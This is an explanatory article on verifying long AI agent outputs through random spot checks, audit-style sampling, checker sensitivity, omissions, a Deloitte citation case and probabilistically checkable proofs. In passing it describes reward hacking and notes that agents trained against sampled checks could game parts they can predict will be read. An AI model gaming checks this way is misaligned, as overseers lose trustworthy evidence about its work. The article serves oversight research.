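# Checking Long AI Agent Outputs by Decomposition and Random Spot Checks

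## Why long agent deliverables are expensive to check

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, writing and running code, looking things up, and using the results to decide what to do next. The agents of 2026 can produce programs, reports and experiments that would take a skilled person a day or more, and their developers hope to give them projects of several weeks. Someone then has to check the complete output of the task, called the deliverable. Checking a ten-line function takes a minute, but checking a codebase of several hundred files can take nearly as long as writing it did, because a reviewer who wants to be sure of the result must rebuild much of the reasoning behind it.

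In an outcome check, a reviewer judges only the finished deliverable. A proposed alternative that takes less effort is to check parts, which are pieces small enough for a person to judge in one sitting, such as a claim in a report, a function in a program, a clause in a contract, or a step in a proof. The reviewer might pick parts at random, as an auditor picks invoices, or stop the agent at intermediate points, and infer from a few hours' reading how the rest of several weeks' work turned out. Whether that inference is sound matters for training as well as quality control. Developers train agents on reviewers' verdicts, so the effort needed to judge long work affects how fast agents can learn to do it.

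### Time horizons

Forecasters often express the progress of agents as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, which one can write as

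p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the predicted chance that the model succeeds, and β sets how steeply success falls off with length. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes. Across models, the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

The time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed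 results on the rest.

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to that page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and introduces much longer and more open-ended tasks.

The ceiling comes from a shortage of long tasks. At the start of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of them eight hours or longer, and the newest models failed few of them (METR, 2026). With so few hard tasks, the upper end of an estimate is poorly constrained. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. It is hard to write tasks that would take a person weeks and that a program can still grade, and this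 limits the measurement of agents much as it limits their training.

### The bottleneck argument

Developers now train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. This score is the training signal, and the model cannot learn from an attempt without it. In mathematics and coding, a program can often produce the score by checking the answer or running tests.

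The argument then claims that no such program exists for long, open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined and slow to confirm. Judging such work takes hours of expert time, and longer deliverables take more. It may also take several experts, since, as Lee observes, people might not agree on whether a finished task was done well. The premise is false for some very large software tasks, which remain easy to verify.

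A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt behind it. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025).

Ord compares this with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each prediction. The next token becomes less surprising as the model improves, and Ord puts the amount learned at about 3 bits per token for most of training. He checks this against a rough description of GPT-4 as having about 10^12 parameters, able to store about 3×10^13 bits, and being trained on about 10^13 tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

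In reinforcement learning, the model generates a whole chain of reasoning before it receives a verdict. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. At more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. The gain per token is even smaller on longer tasks. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output, and Ord guesses that around a million of them were output. One bit per million tokens is on the order of a million times less than the few bits per token gained in pre-training. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who calls it "a slow way to make progress" when a model learns a single bit from each month-long project.

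The month in Newman's line is a month of human work. An agent may finish that work much faster, and a developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel. The scarce quantity is information per unit of computing and, where people do the grading, per expert hour.

Even one bit is a maximum. If a model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

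bits. This equals 1 at p = 0.5, about 0.47 at p = 0.9 and only 0.08 at p = 0.99. Ord draws the consequence for reliability: a developer who wants to push a model past 99% must train on tasks it mostly gets right, where each verdict says little that is new. GPT-5's record points the same way. If a developer's training tasks divided as METR's did, into a third always passed, a third always failed and a third mixed, two attempts in three would yield almost no information, although the average success rate was one half.

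Ord heavily qualifies the argument. His figures are upper limits, and a higher limit for pre-training does not guarantee that a model learns more from it. Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has very little value. A grader can also give partial credit, and a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He concludes that such arguments may carry "a lot less weight than they initially suggest", but he thinks a factor of a million probably still has practical effects.

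He also has to explain why reinforcement learning had worked so well over the preceding year. His best guess is that it teaches narrow skills very well but doesn't transfer them to other tasks, as when DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at one game without getting any better at the next. If so, training on verdicts that carry little information would lead to strong results in the domains developers chose to train on and weak results elsewhere.

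### What the verdicts would cost

Ord's argument applies even when a program grades the work automatically, and the problem is much worse when humans must review it. To illustrate with assumed numbers, suppose a task takes one month, or 167 working hours, and an expert can review the deliverable in a tenth of that time, about 17 hours. A training run of 10,000 attempts would then need about 167,000 hours of expert review, which is over 80 person-years. That review would yield at most 10,000 bits of information, or 1.25 kilobytes.

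| Review time per attempt | Expert hours for 10,000 attempts | Person-years (2,000 hours each) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the task, about 83 hours | about 833,000 | about 417 |
| A tenth of the task, about 17 hours | about 167,000 | about 83 |
| A fixed spot check of one hour | 10,000 | 5 |

A large developer could easily pay for the bottom row. The middle row is a serious expense, though perhaps not a prohibitive one, and finding that many experts in one narrow field may be harder than paying them. The table also leaves out an obvious way to save money, which is to have another model do the grading. METR's November results give some reason for caution about this. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. If a model cannot tell good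 open-ended work from bad, its grades are cheap but poor for training other models.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Ord and Newman argue for a bottleneck in terms of training, and others have reached a related conclusion from measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that tests scored mechanically as pass or fail select for clear-cut tasks and so overstate what agents can do. He puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours on METR's tasks. For real work inside AI companies, he estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks at the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's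 standard for an employee.

These gaps fit the bottleneck argument but don't prove it. Part of Naam's gap comes from how one counts human time. METR's testers start each task without background, as a new hire would, and Naam says a specialist who knows the project could finish up to ten times faster. Agents also lack context that employees have. The trend inside OpenAI is harder to explain if the bottleneck is already in effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task, as Ord's guess would suggest, with 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. But a colleague can still review an eight-hour task in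 an afternoon, so the figures don't show what happens on tasks that take a month.

Others extrapolate the curve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in 2025 in which agents would by now handle coding tasks that take people months. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated a current horizon of 30 to 40 hours. Naam cites both to dispute them. Such extrapolations don't account for what it takes to judge whether the work is correct.

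METR looked for obstacles directly when it reviewed internal data at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026. It saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can hardly check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The review's index of progress also covers tasks that are easy to verify, and a shortage of verdicts on open-ended work would show up last in such an index.

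One way around the bottleneck is to train a model on checkable tasks in the hope that the skills carry over to the rest, so that nobody needs to grade thousands of month-long projects. The other is to make grading those projects take less work.

### The reply from partial checking

A reviewer who judges 20 parts separately might spend one hour instead of the 17 needed for a full review, and return up to 20 bits of information instead of the single bit in an overall verdict. Partial checking would therefore make feedback faster to produce and more informative, as would rewards for single steps or milestones. Ord's doubt about how many of the extra bits a model can use also applies here. Researchers on AI oversight have worked on the underlying idea for years. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate between two models in which the human judge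 rules only on small sub-claims of the full argument.

For the reply to succeed with long deliverables in general, four things have to be true:

1. The work splits into parts that a reviewer can judge separately.
2. The errors that matter are frequent enough for sampling to find them.
3. The checks stay valid when a developer trains a model against them.
4. Sound parts make a sound whole.

None of these is safe to assume. METR designs its long tasks so that nobody can trivially split them. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand. This does not by itself refute the reply, because work that is hard to divide can still be easy to check in parts. A proof may take one mathematician a year of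 connected thought to find, but a referee can then check it line by line.

The frequency of errors depends on the kind of work. A careless report may have a wrong figure on every other page, so checking a few pages will reveal the problem. A trading program may lose all the money because of a single wrong sign in one of its thousands of functions, and a small sample would probably miss it.

Training pushes an agent to do well on whatever the checker looks at. Even with full automatic scoring, METR searches its agents' runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended, and several people review each flagged run. A checker who reads only a sample leaves more room for reward hacking, unless the agent cannot predict which parts the checker will read.

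METR found in follow-up work that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the result as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. A program can pass every automatic test its developers wrote and still be too poor for them to want to maintain.

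## Random sampling of parts and the errors it misses

We can use elementary probability to calculate how frequent errors must be for a spot check to be likely to find them. Auditors and factory inspectors used this method long before it was applied to AI agents.

Suppose a report makes 400 factual claims. A checker picks 59 at random, compares each with its source, and accepts the report if all 59 are right. The false acceptance probability is the chance that a report with too many errors passes this check. The residual error rate is the share of claims still wrong in the reports that pass. The two can differ widely because the residual error rate also depends on how often the agent writes bad reports.

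### The chance of missing every error

Suppose a fraction p of all parts is wrong. A part drawn at random is then right with probability 1 − p, and a checker who draws n parts independently finds nothing wrong with probability

(1 − p)^n

For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 4.8%. With 58 parts it would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that keeps the risk under 5%.

Independent draws would let the checker pick the same part twice. A sensible checker doesn't, and this helps a little. If D of N parts are wrong, the chance that the first part drawn is right is (N − D)/N, the chance that the next is right too is (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying n such factors gives

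C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 20 wrong parts among 400, a sample of 59 misses all of them 3.8% of the time.

| Wrong parts among 400 | Chance that 59 random parts include none of them | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 380 |
| 2 | 73% | 311 |
| 5 | 45% | 180 |
| 10 | 20% | 103 |
| 20 | 3.8% | 55 |
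| 40 | 0.1% | 28 |

If the only fault in a trading program of 400 functions is one wrong sign, a checker who reads 59 functions at random has a 59/400, or 15%, chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the checker must read 380 functions, which is nearly the whole program.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the error rate when a sample contains no errors. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms yields n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a checker finds no errors in n sampled parts, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound is 5.1% for 59 parts and 1% for 300.

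The rule does not depend on the size of the deliverable, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A clean sample of 59 supports the same 5% bound for 400 parts and for 40,000. But for 40,000 parts, that bound allows up to 2,000 errors. A buyer who can tolerate fewer than 20 errors in total, however long the work, needs to sample about 14% of it, which is 55 parts out of 400 or roughly 5,600 out of 40,000. The effort then grows in proportion to the deliverable and stays at about a seventh of a full review.

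### What remains in accepted work

The 95% in the rule of three describes how often the check rejects bad deliverables, not the share of accepted deliverables that are good. For example, an agent might leave two wrong parts in half of its reports and 20 in the other half. Reports with two errors pass 73% of the time and those with 20 pass 3.8% of the time, so about 5% of the accepted reports contain 20 errors. The residual error rate is 0.7%.

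Suppose a worse agent puts 20 errors in nine out of ten reports. The false acceptance probability for such a report is still 3.8%, but nearly a third of the accepted reports now contain 20 errors, and the residual error rate is 1.9%. A buyer who knows only that the check catches 96% of bad reports would greatly overestimate the quality of the accepted ones. To judge that quality accurately, the buyer also needs the agent's record, including the reports that failed.

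### When the checker overlooks a fault

So far the checker has noticed every fault in every part. Suppose instead that the checker notices a fault only 70% of the time. With checker sensitivity s, each draw exposes an error with probability sp, and the chance of finding nothing becomes

(1 − sp)^n

At s = 70%, p = 5% and n = 59, the chance of missing every error is 0.965^59, or about 12%. That is more than double the earlier risk, and bringing it back under 5% requires checking 85 parts. For the single wrong sign, the chance of detection falls from 15% to 10%. Reading all 400 parts would raise it only to 70%, and getting it above 95% would take three independent readers of the whole program.

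An average sensitivity of 70% can also describe two different situations. A checker might have a 70% chance of noticing each of the 20 errors, or might always notice 14 of them, such as wrong dates, and never notice the other six, such as a misread statistical test. The formula gives 12% for both. But in the second case, neither a larger sample nor a second reader with the same training will find the other six. A developer can estimate sensitivity by planting known errors among the parts, if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

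### How auditors sample

Financial auditors face much the same problem because they cannot inspect every invoice of a large company. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States, and its *AS 2315* includes an example close to the one above. An auditor tests whether staff followed a procedure, such as getting approval for each payment. If the auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and finds no deviations in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low. If there are two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that this risk is too high, while a single deviation is a matter of judgement. With a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one deviation about 19% of the time.

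The auditor thus chooses the tolerable rate before examining the sample. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when the auditor will rely heavily on the procedure and has little other evidence, and 10% or more when other tests support it. Someone who commissions work from an agent would also have to decide in advance what share of wrong parts is acceptable and how to count different errors, since a broken link in a footnote shouldn't count the same as an invented source.

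Many other countries use national editions of International Standard on Auditing 530. The Irish edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), issued by the audit regulator IAASA, distinguishes sampling risk from non-sampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the same procedure would have produced if applied to every item. Non-sampling risk covers every other reason for a wrong conclusion, including choosing a bad procedure and failing to recognise a visible error. In the example, the 3.8% is sampling risk, and the rise to 12% comes from non-sampling risk. The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible. That may be reasonable for invoices, but it's a strong assumption for a reviewer reading an agent's statistical code.

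Much of the Irish standard concerns how to pick the items. A computer can pick them at random, or pick every fiftieth item from a random start, provided the records have no pattern that repeats every fifty. IAASA warns against drawing conclusions about the whole from blocks of neighbouring items, because neighbours tend to be alike. Suppose a codebase has 20 files of 20 functions each, and all 20 faulty functions are in one file. A checker who draws 60 functions at random from the whole codebase finds at least one faulty function about 96% of the time. A checker who reads three whole files chosen at random, also 60 functions, finds the bad file 15% of the time. Reviewers will be tempted to read whole files because the functions in them make sense together.

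Auditors must treat errors in a sample as evidence of more errors in the rest of the records. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatement must assume about $60,000 in the whole. IAASA lets an auditor treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work shows that the rest of the records are free of it. An item the auditor cannot examine, for example because the client has lost the paperwork, counts as an error. By these rules, a reviewer who finds three wrong claims among 59 should expect about 20 in the full report, so correcting only those three is not enough. The reviewer should also count a claim as wrong if its source cannot be found.

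Auditors also combine a sample with other evidence. The PCAOB offers a simple model of the overall risk that a material error survives:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

Here IR is the risk that the error arises, CR the risk that the company's own controls miss it, AP the risk that the auditor's other tests miss it, and TD the risk that the sample misses it. With an overall risk target of 5%, IR = 1, CR = 0.5 and AP = 0.3, the sample can be allowed a 33% risk of missing the error. For an agent's codebase, automatic tests could take the place of the company's controls, and a review by another model could take the place of the auditor's other tests. At a tolerable error rate of 5%, the spot check could then shrink from 59 parts to 22.

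The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. When the same model writes the code, the tests and the review, a misreading of the specification will probably pass all three. If every error that gets past the model's review also gets past the tests, the overall risk doubles to 10%. A human reader has a different background from the model, which is a reason to keep the random sample large even when the automatic layers look strong.

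### Reading the important parts more often

Simple random sampling gives a misspelt heading and a fatal sign error the same chance of selection. Auditors avoid this by dividing the records into groups, which is called stratification. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one that could by itself make the accounts materially wrong, and to sample from the rest. IAASA describes a balance in which 20% of the items hold 90% of the value, so testing those items covers most of the balance. A conclusion drawn from a sample applies only to the group the sample came from.

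In the 400-part example, a checker might judge 40 parts to be critical, read them all, and use the remaining 19 reads on the other 360. If the fatal error is in a critical part, an attentive checker is now certain to find it, instead of finding it 15% of the time. But the checker has weaker evidence about the other 360 parts. If 5% of them are wrong, 19 reads will miss all the errors about 37% of the time.

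Monetary-unit sampling reaches a similar result without a sharp boundary. The auditor treats every dollar in the accounts as a separate item, samples dollars, and examines the invoice each sampled dollar belongs to. A $10,000 invoice is therefore 100 times as likely to be selected as a $100 one. If the checker gives each of the 40 critical parts a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 1, the weights total 760. To draw 59 parts, the checker lays the weights end to end, picks a random starting point within the first 12.9 units, and selects the part at that point and at every 12.9 units after it. A critical part has a 78% chance of selection, and an ordinary part just under 8%. Any part with a weight above 12.9 is certain to be selected.

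Accountants can read an item's value off the invoice, but someone has to assign weights to the parts of an agent's work. Reasonable proxies for importance include how many other functions call a function and whether a report's conclusion depends on a claim. These proxies would have helped with the trading program only if the faulty function had looked important beforehand. Monetary weighting has the same weakness. It is good at finding overstated amounts, but an item recorded at far less than its true value has a small chance of selection, and one recorded at zero has none.

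### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers buy screws, fuses and cartridges in large lots. Testing every piece can be too expensive, and the test can destroy the piece. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out rules for accepting or rejecting a lot from a sample. A simple rule has two numbers, the sample size n and the maximum number of defects c that the buyer will accept in the sample. The spot check above has n = 59 and c = 0.

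Engineers describe such a rule by its operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of accepting a lot against the share of defective pieces in it. If a checker read every part without mistakes, the curve would stay at 100% up to the tolerable error rate and then drop straight to zero. The curve for a sample of 59 parts falls gradually, from 100% for a perfect deliverable to 73% with two wrong parts in 400 and 3.8% with 20. The check therefore rejects 27% of deliverables in which only half a percent of the parts are wrong. A buyer can make the curve steeper by reading more parts. Reading 93 parts and permitting one error still meets the 95% target for catching a 5% error rate, while a deliverable with two wrong parts fails only about 5% of the time.

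The average outgoing quality limit is the highest long-run error rate that can remain after checking, however bad the agent becomes. It assumes that the buyer inspects every piece of a rejected lot and replaces all the defects. Very good lots pass with few defects, and very bad lots nearly always fail and come out clean, so the average is worst for lots in between. For the 59-part check, the worst case is deliverables with six wrong parts. They pass 38% of the time and are corrected otherwise, which leaves an average of 2.3 wrong parts, or 0.57% of the deliverable.

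This guarantee is weaker for agents' work for two reasons. First, it assumes that full inspection finds every error, but inspection with 70% sensitivity misses about 30% of them. A deliverable with 40 wrong parts would almost certainly fail the sample and go through full review, yet about 12 errors would remain, or 3% of its parts. The residual error rate therefore has no fixed ceiling and rises with the number of errors the agent makes. Second, the guarantee limits only the average error rate, so a deliverable can still contain a single fatal error.

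Maintaining the limit also takes a lot of review time. If a full review takes 17 hours, as assumed earlier for a month-long task, reading 59 of 400 parts takes about two and a half. When every deliverable contains one wrong part, the average review time, including full reviews after a failed sample, is 4.6 hours. It rises to 11.5 hours with six wrong parts and more than 16 hours with 20. When failed deliverables must be repaired, spot checks therefore save most of the review time only if the agent already makes few errors. In training, the developer needs only a verdict and can discard failed attempts, so the checker can stop at the first error, or after two and a half hours if none turns up.

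### Omissions

Random sampling misses omissions because it can't select a part that the agent never wrote. A report on a drug may describe 30 trials correctly and leave out the two in which patients died. A program may have no function for restoring a backup. Sampling more parts doesn't help, since even reading all 400 would not reveal one that the agent should have written and didn't.

Companies may hide a debt by never entering it in their accounts, and the PCAOB notes that an auditor can't detect such omissions by sampling the entries that exist. Auditors instead sample from a source that would contain the missing items and trace the sampled items into the accounts. To look for unrecorded debts, they pick payments that the company made after the end of the year and check whether each one settled a bill that belonged in that year's accounts. To look for unrecorded sales, they pick shipping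 documents and check that each shipment has a matching sale.

For an agent's deliverable, the source might be the client's list of requirements, the customer complaints that a new version should fix, or the results of a literature search. The checker draws entries from that source and looks for each one in the deliverable. The same calculation as before applies: if all of 59 entries drawn from a long list of requirements are in the program, then with 95% confidence the program leaves out fewer than about 5% of the requirements.

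The checker has to get the list of requirements from somewhere other than the agent, because an agent that overlooked a requirement will probably have left it off its own list. Often no complete list exists. A client may have thought it too obvious to write down that the program should restore backups. Open-ended research is harder still, since nobody has a list of the experiments a good scientist would have thought of. Tracing entries one at a time also doesn't expose contradictions between parts that are each acceptable alone.

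### A test on a real report

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the Targeted Compliance Framework, an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The report was 237 pages long and cost $290,000 (Fortune, 2025). Deloitte used a language model for part of the work, though no agent wrote the report. In a letter that the Australian Department of Finance released, Deloitte explained that its staff had given AI tools a list of sources and the draft citations and asked the tools to complete the citations in the house style.

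Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he knew did not exist. After he alerted the press, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report, checked its footnotes one by one. The table the department released has 140 entries for 141 footnotes and marks 46 entries, covering 52 footnotes, as needing review, though some of these have only a wrong date or an outdated link. Shmatko, Esau and Cui (2025) count more narrowly in *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, listing 20 footnotes whose sources both their software and their own expert judged to be fake or unavailable online, although their headline figure is 19. Their company sells the software, so they have a commercial interest in the count, but the department's table also lists most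 of the 20 as untraceable or non-existent.

With these counts, the formula without replacement gives the chance that a reader who picked footnotes at random would have met a bad one.

| Footnotes read | At least one of the 20 probable fabrications | At least one of the 52 marked for review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 90% |
| 7 | 67% | 96% |
| 10 | 80% | 99% |
| 19 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Checking 19 footnotes would have given a 95% chance of finding a probable fabrication. A checker who caught only 70% of the fabrications they examined would have needed about 29. Either check would have taken an afternoon, whereas the report took half a year. The footnotes had to be chosen at random because the earliest of the 20 probable fabrications is in footnote 14, so a reader who checked only the first 13 would have found none.

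People checked the footnotes before publication. Three days before the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine with broken links and three with page numbers. A search for broken links can't find an invented book that has no link. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some of the errors. In a later apology, it conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Auditors call this kind of failure non-sampling risk, because a larger sample examined in the same way would have found more broken links but still missed invented books without links.

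The department's table gives a rough estimate of checker sensitivity. The report cites one investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman five times as "Report No 3" of 2017, when it was No 2. The table marks the mistake at footnotes 52, 79 and 100 but misses it at 85 and 132, a sensitivity of three in five. For the non-existent book by Crawford that Rudge had spotted, which the report cites six times, the sensitivity was six in six. Checkers tend to catch gross errors and miss slight ones, and a single figure for sensitivity hides this difference.

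Finding out that a report contains fabrications is also much easier than finding the worst one. A journalist discovered that two sentences the report attributed to a federal judge do not appear in the court's orders. If that counts as a single error attached to one of the 141 footnotes, a random sample of 19 footnotes would include it only 13% of the time. Accurate footnotes would also have been little evidence that Deloitte had analysed the compliance system correctly, since its technical findings rested largely on the system's code.

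Deloitte at first treated the errors as isolated, which auditors are supposed to avoid. On 22 August 2025, after a newspaper had asked about four works, the firm drafted a statement that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources. Its own fuller review then found further errors. Correspondence released by DEWR shows that the department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. According to the same correspondence, the corrected version also added to its methodology that Deloitte had used a language model to help analyse the system's code. Checking all 141 footnotes would not have exposed that omission.

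The corrected version followed what Deloitte called a comprehensive independent review under its Chief Risk Officer. Even so, DEWR replaced it with another version on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

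## Probabilistically checkable proofs and what they require

Sampling rarely finds a single fatal error, because the checker has to pick the one part that contains it. In 1992 computer scientists showed how to rewrite any mathematical proof so that a false claim causes faults in a large share of the text. A reader then needs to check only a few random places, however long the proof is. This result, the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof"), is the best mathematical precedent for judging long work from a few random parts, but it depends on conditions that most agent outputs don't meet.

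### The theorem

A prover writes a proof of some claim, and a computer program called the verifier checks it. The verifier reads the claim in full, picks a few positions in the proof at random, reads the symbols there, and accepts or rejects. Completeness is the chance that the verifier accepts when the claim is true and the proof is in the prescribed format. Soundness is the highest chance that it accepts a false claim, whatever the prover writes. The query count is the number of symbols it reads from the proof.

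In the standard version, completeness is 1, soundness is 1/2 and the query count is a constant. A false claim therefore has at most a 2^−10 chance, or about 0.1%, of surviving ten independent runs. These odds don't depend on the length of the proof, as Sudan explained in *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs*. They also hold against a dishonest prover who knows exactly how the verifier works, because the limit of 1/2 in the formal definition in *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* applies to every string that could be submitted as a proof of a false claim.

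Complexity theorists write the theorem as

NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)]

NP is the class of claims whose ordinary proofs a computer can check in time at most some fixed power of the claim's length n. The brackets give the number of random bits the verifier uses, which grows with the logarithm of n, and the number of symbols it reads, which stays constant. Course notes for the University of Washington's *CSE 533* describe a verifier, due to Johan Håstad, that reads only three bits and checks whether their sum is even or odd. It accepts correct proofs with probability 1 − ε and false claims with probability at most 1/2 + ε, for any constant ε above zero. According to the same notes, another construction keeps the length of the new proof to n times a power of log n.

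The theorem came out of two papers, according to lecture notes from TIFR, the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai. In the first, Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra reduced the number of queries to about the square root of log n. In the second, Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy made it constant. In 2005 Irit Dinur found a different proof, which Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, call dramatically simpler.

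### How an encoding spreads an error

The Hadamard code, one of the building blocks of these proofs, shows the mechanism on a small scale. It encodes a three-bit string, such as x = 101, as eight bits, one for each subset of the three positions. Each bit records whether x has an odd number of ones in that subset.

| Positions in the subset | none | 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
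| Encoding of 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoding of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strings 101 and 100 differ in one bit, but their encodings differ in four of eight places, one for each subset that contains position 3. Any two different strings of the same length have encodings that differ in exactly half their places.

A prover might submit eight bits that don't encode any string, so the verifier must check for this. It picks two subsets A and B at random and forms a third, C, from the positions that are in exactly one of them. In a correct encoding, the bit for C is the sum of the bits for A and B, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The verifier reads these three bits and rejects if the sum is wrong. This is the linearity test, which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced in 1990. If a string differs from every correct encoding in at least a fraction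 δ of its bits, the test rejects it with probability at least δ. For example, if the prover flips the second bit in the encoding of 101, 18 of the 64 possible pairs of A and B (28%) reveal the error.

Suppose the prover claims that a long string x satisfies 10,000 equations, each of which states whether the sum of certain bits of x is even or odd. If x violates just one equation, a verifier that checks one at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Instead, the verifier flips a coin for each equation and adds together the equations whose coins land heads. The combined equation is false with probability 1/2, because including or leaving out the violated equation changes whether it holds. The combined equation is also about a sum of certain bits of x, and the encoding stores that sum at a single position. The verifier could therefore test about half of the equations at once by reading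 one bit. Because the prover may have tampered with that bit, the verifier computes its value from two other positions, each random on its own.

A computer can solve these simple equations without help from a prover. To cover all of NP, the equations must also contain products of two bits, and the prover must encode all those products too. The encoding is also far too long, with 2^300 places for a 300-bit string, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The PCP constructions therefore apply the Hadamard code only to tiny pieces and use more compact methods for the rest.

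Dinur's method starts from a network of constraints, at least one of which must fail if the claim is false. Each round of rewriting roughly doubles the share of failing constraints, up to some fixed level, and multiplies the size of the network by a constant. Ten doublings raise that share from one in 10,000 to about one in ten. In each round, the prover writes down, at each point of the network, the values of all nearby points, so that one new constraint checks many old ones together.

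An ordinary proof lacks this protection. If one of its 10,000 lines is false, a referee who reads 50 random lines has a 0.5% chance of finding it. Arora opens a survey of the subject with a mathematician who circulates a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis several thousand pages long. The PCP theorem helps readers check that proof only if the mathematician first rewrites it. Sudan (2009) writes in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* that random checks can reveal errors "provided one is careful in choosing the format".

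According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof*, a prover in the 1990s would have needed thousands of years to produce a PCP for any practical computation, and a planet-sized hard drive to store it. Later versions are much smaller, and some cryptocurrency systems use them. In these systems, a large computer validates a batch of transactions and attaches a proof that it did so correctly. A small computer can then check the proof quickly. An agent could in principle attach a similar proof that a certain program, run on a certain data set, produced the table in its report. This would rule out invented figures but wouldn't show that the program performed the right analysis.

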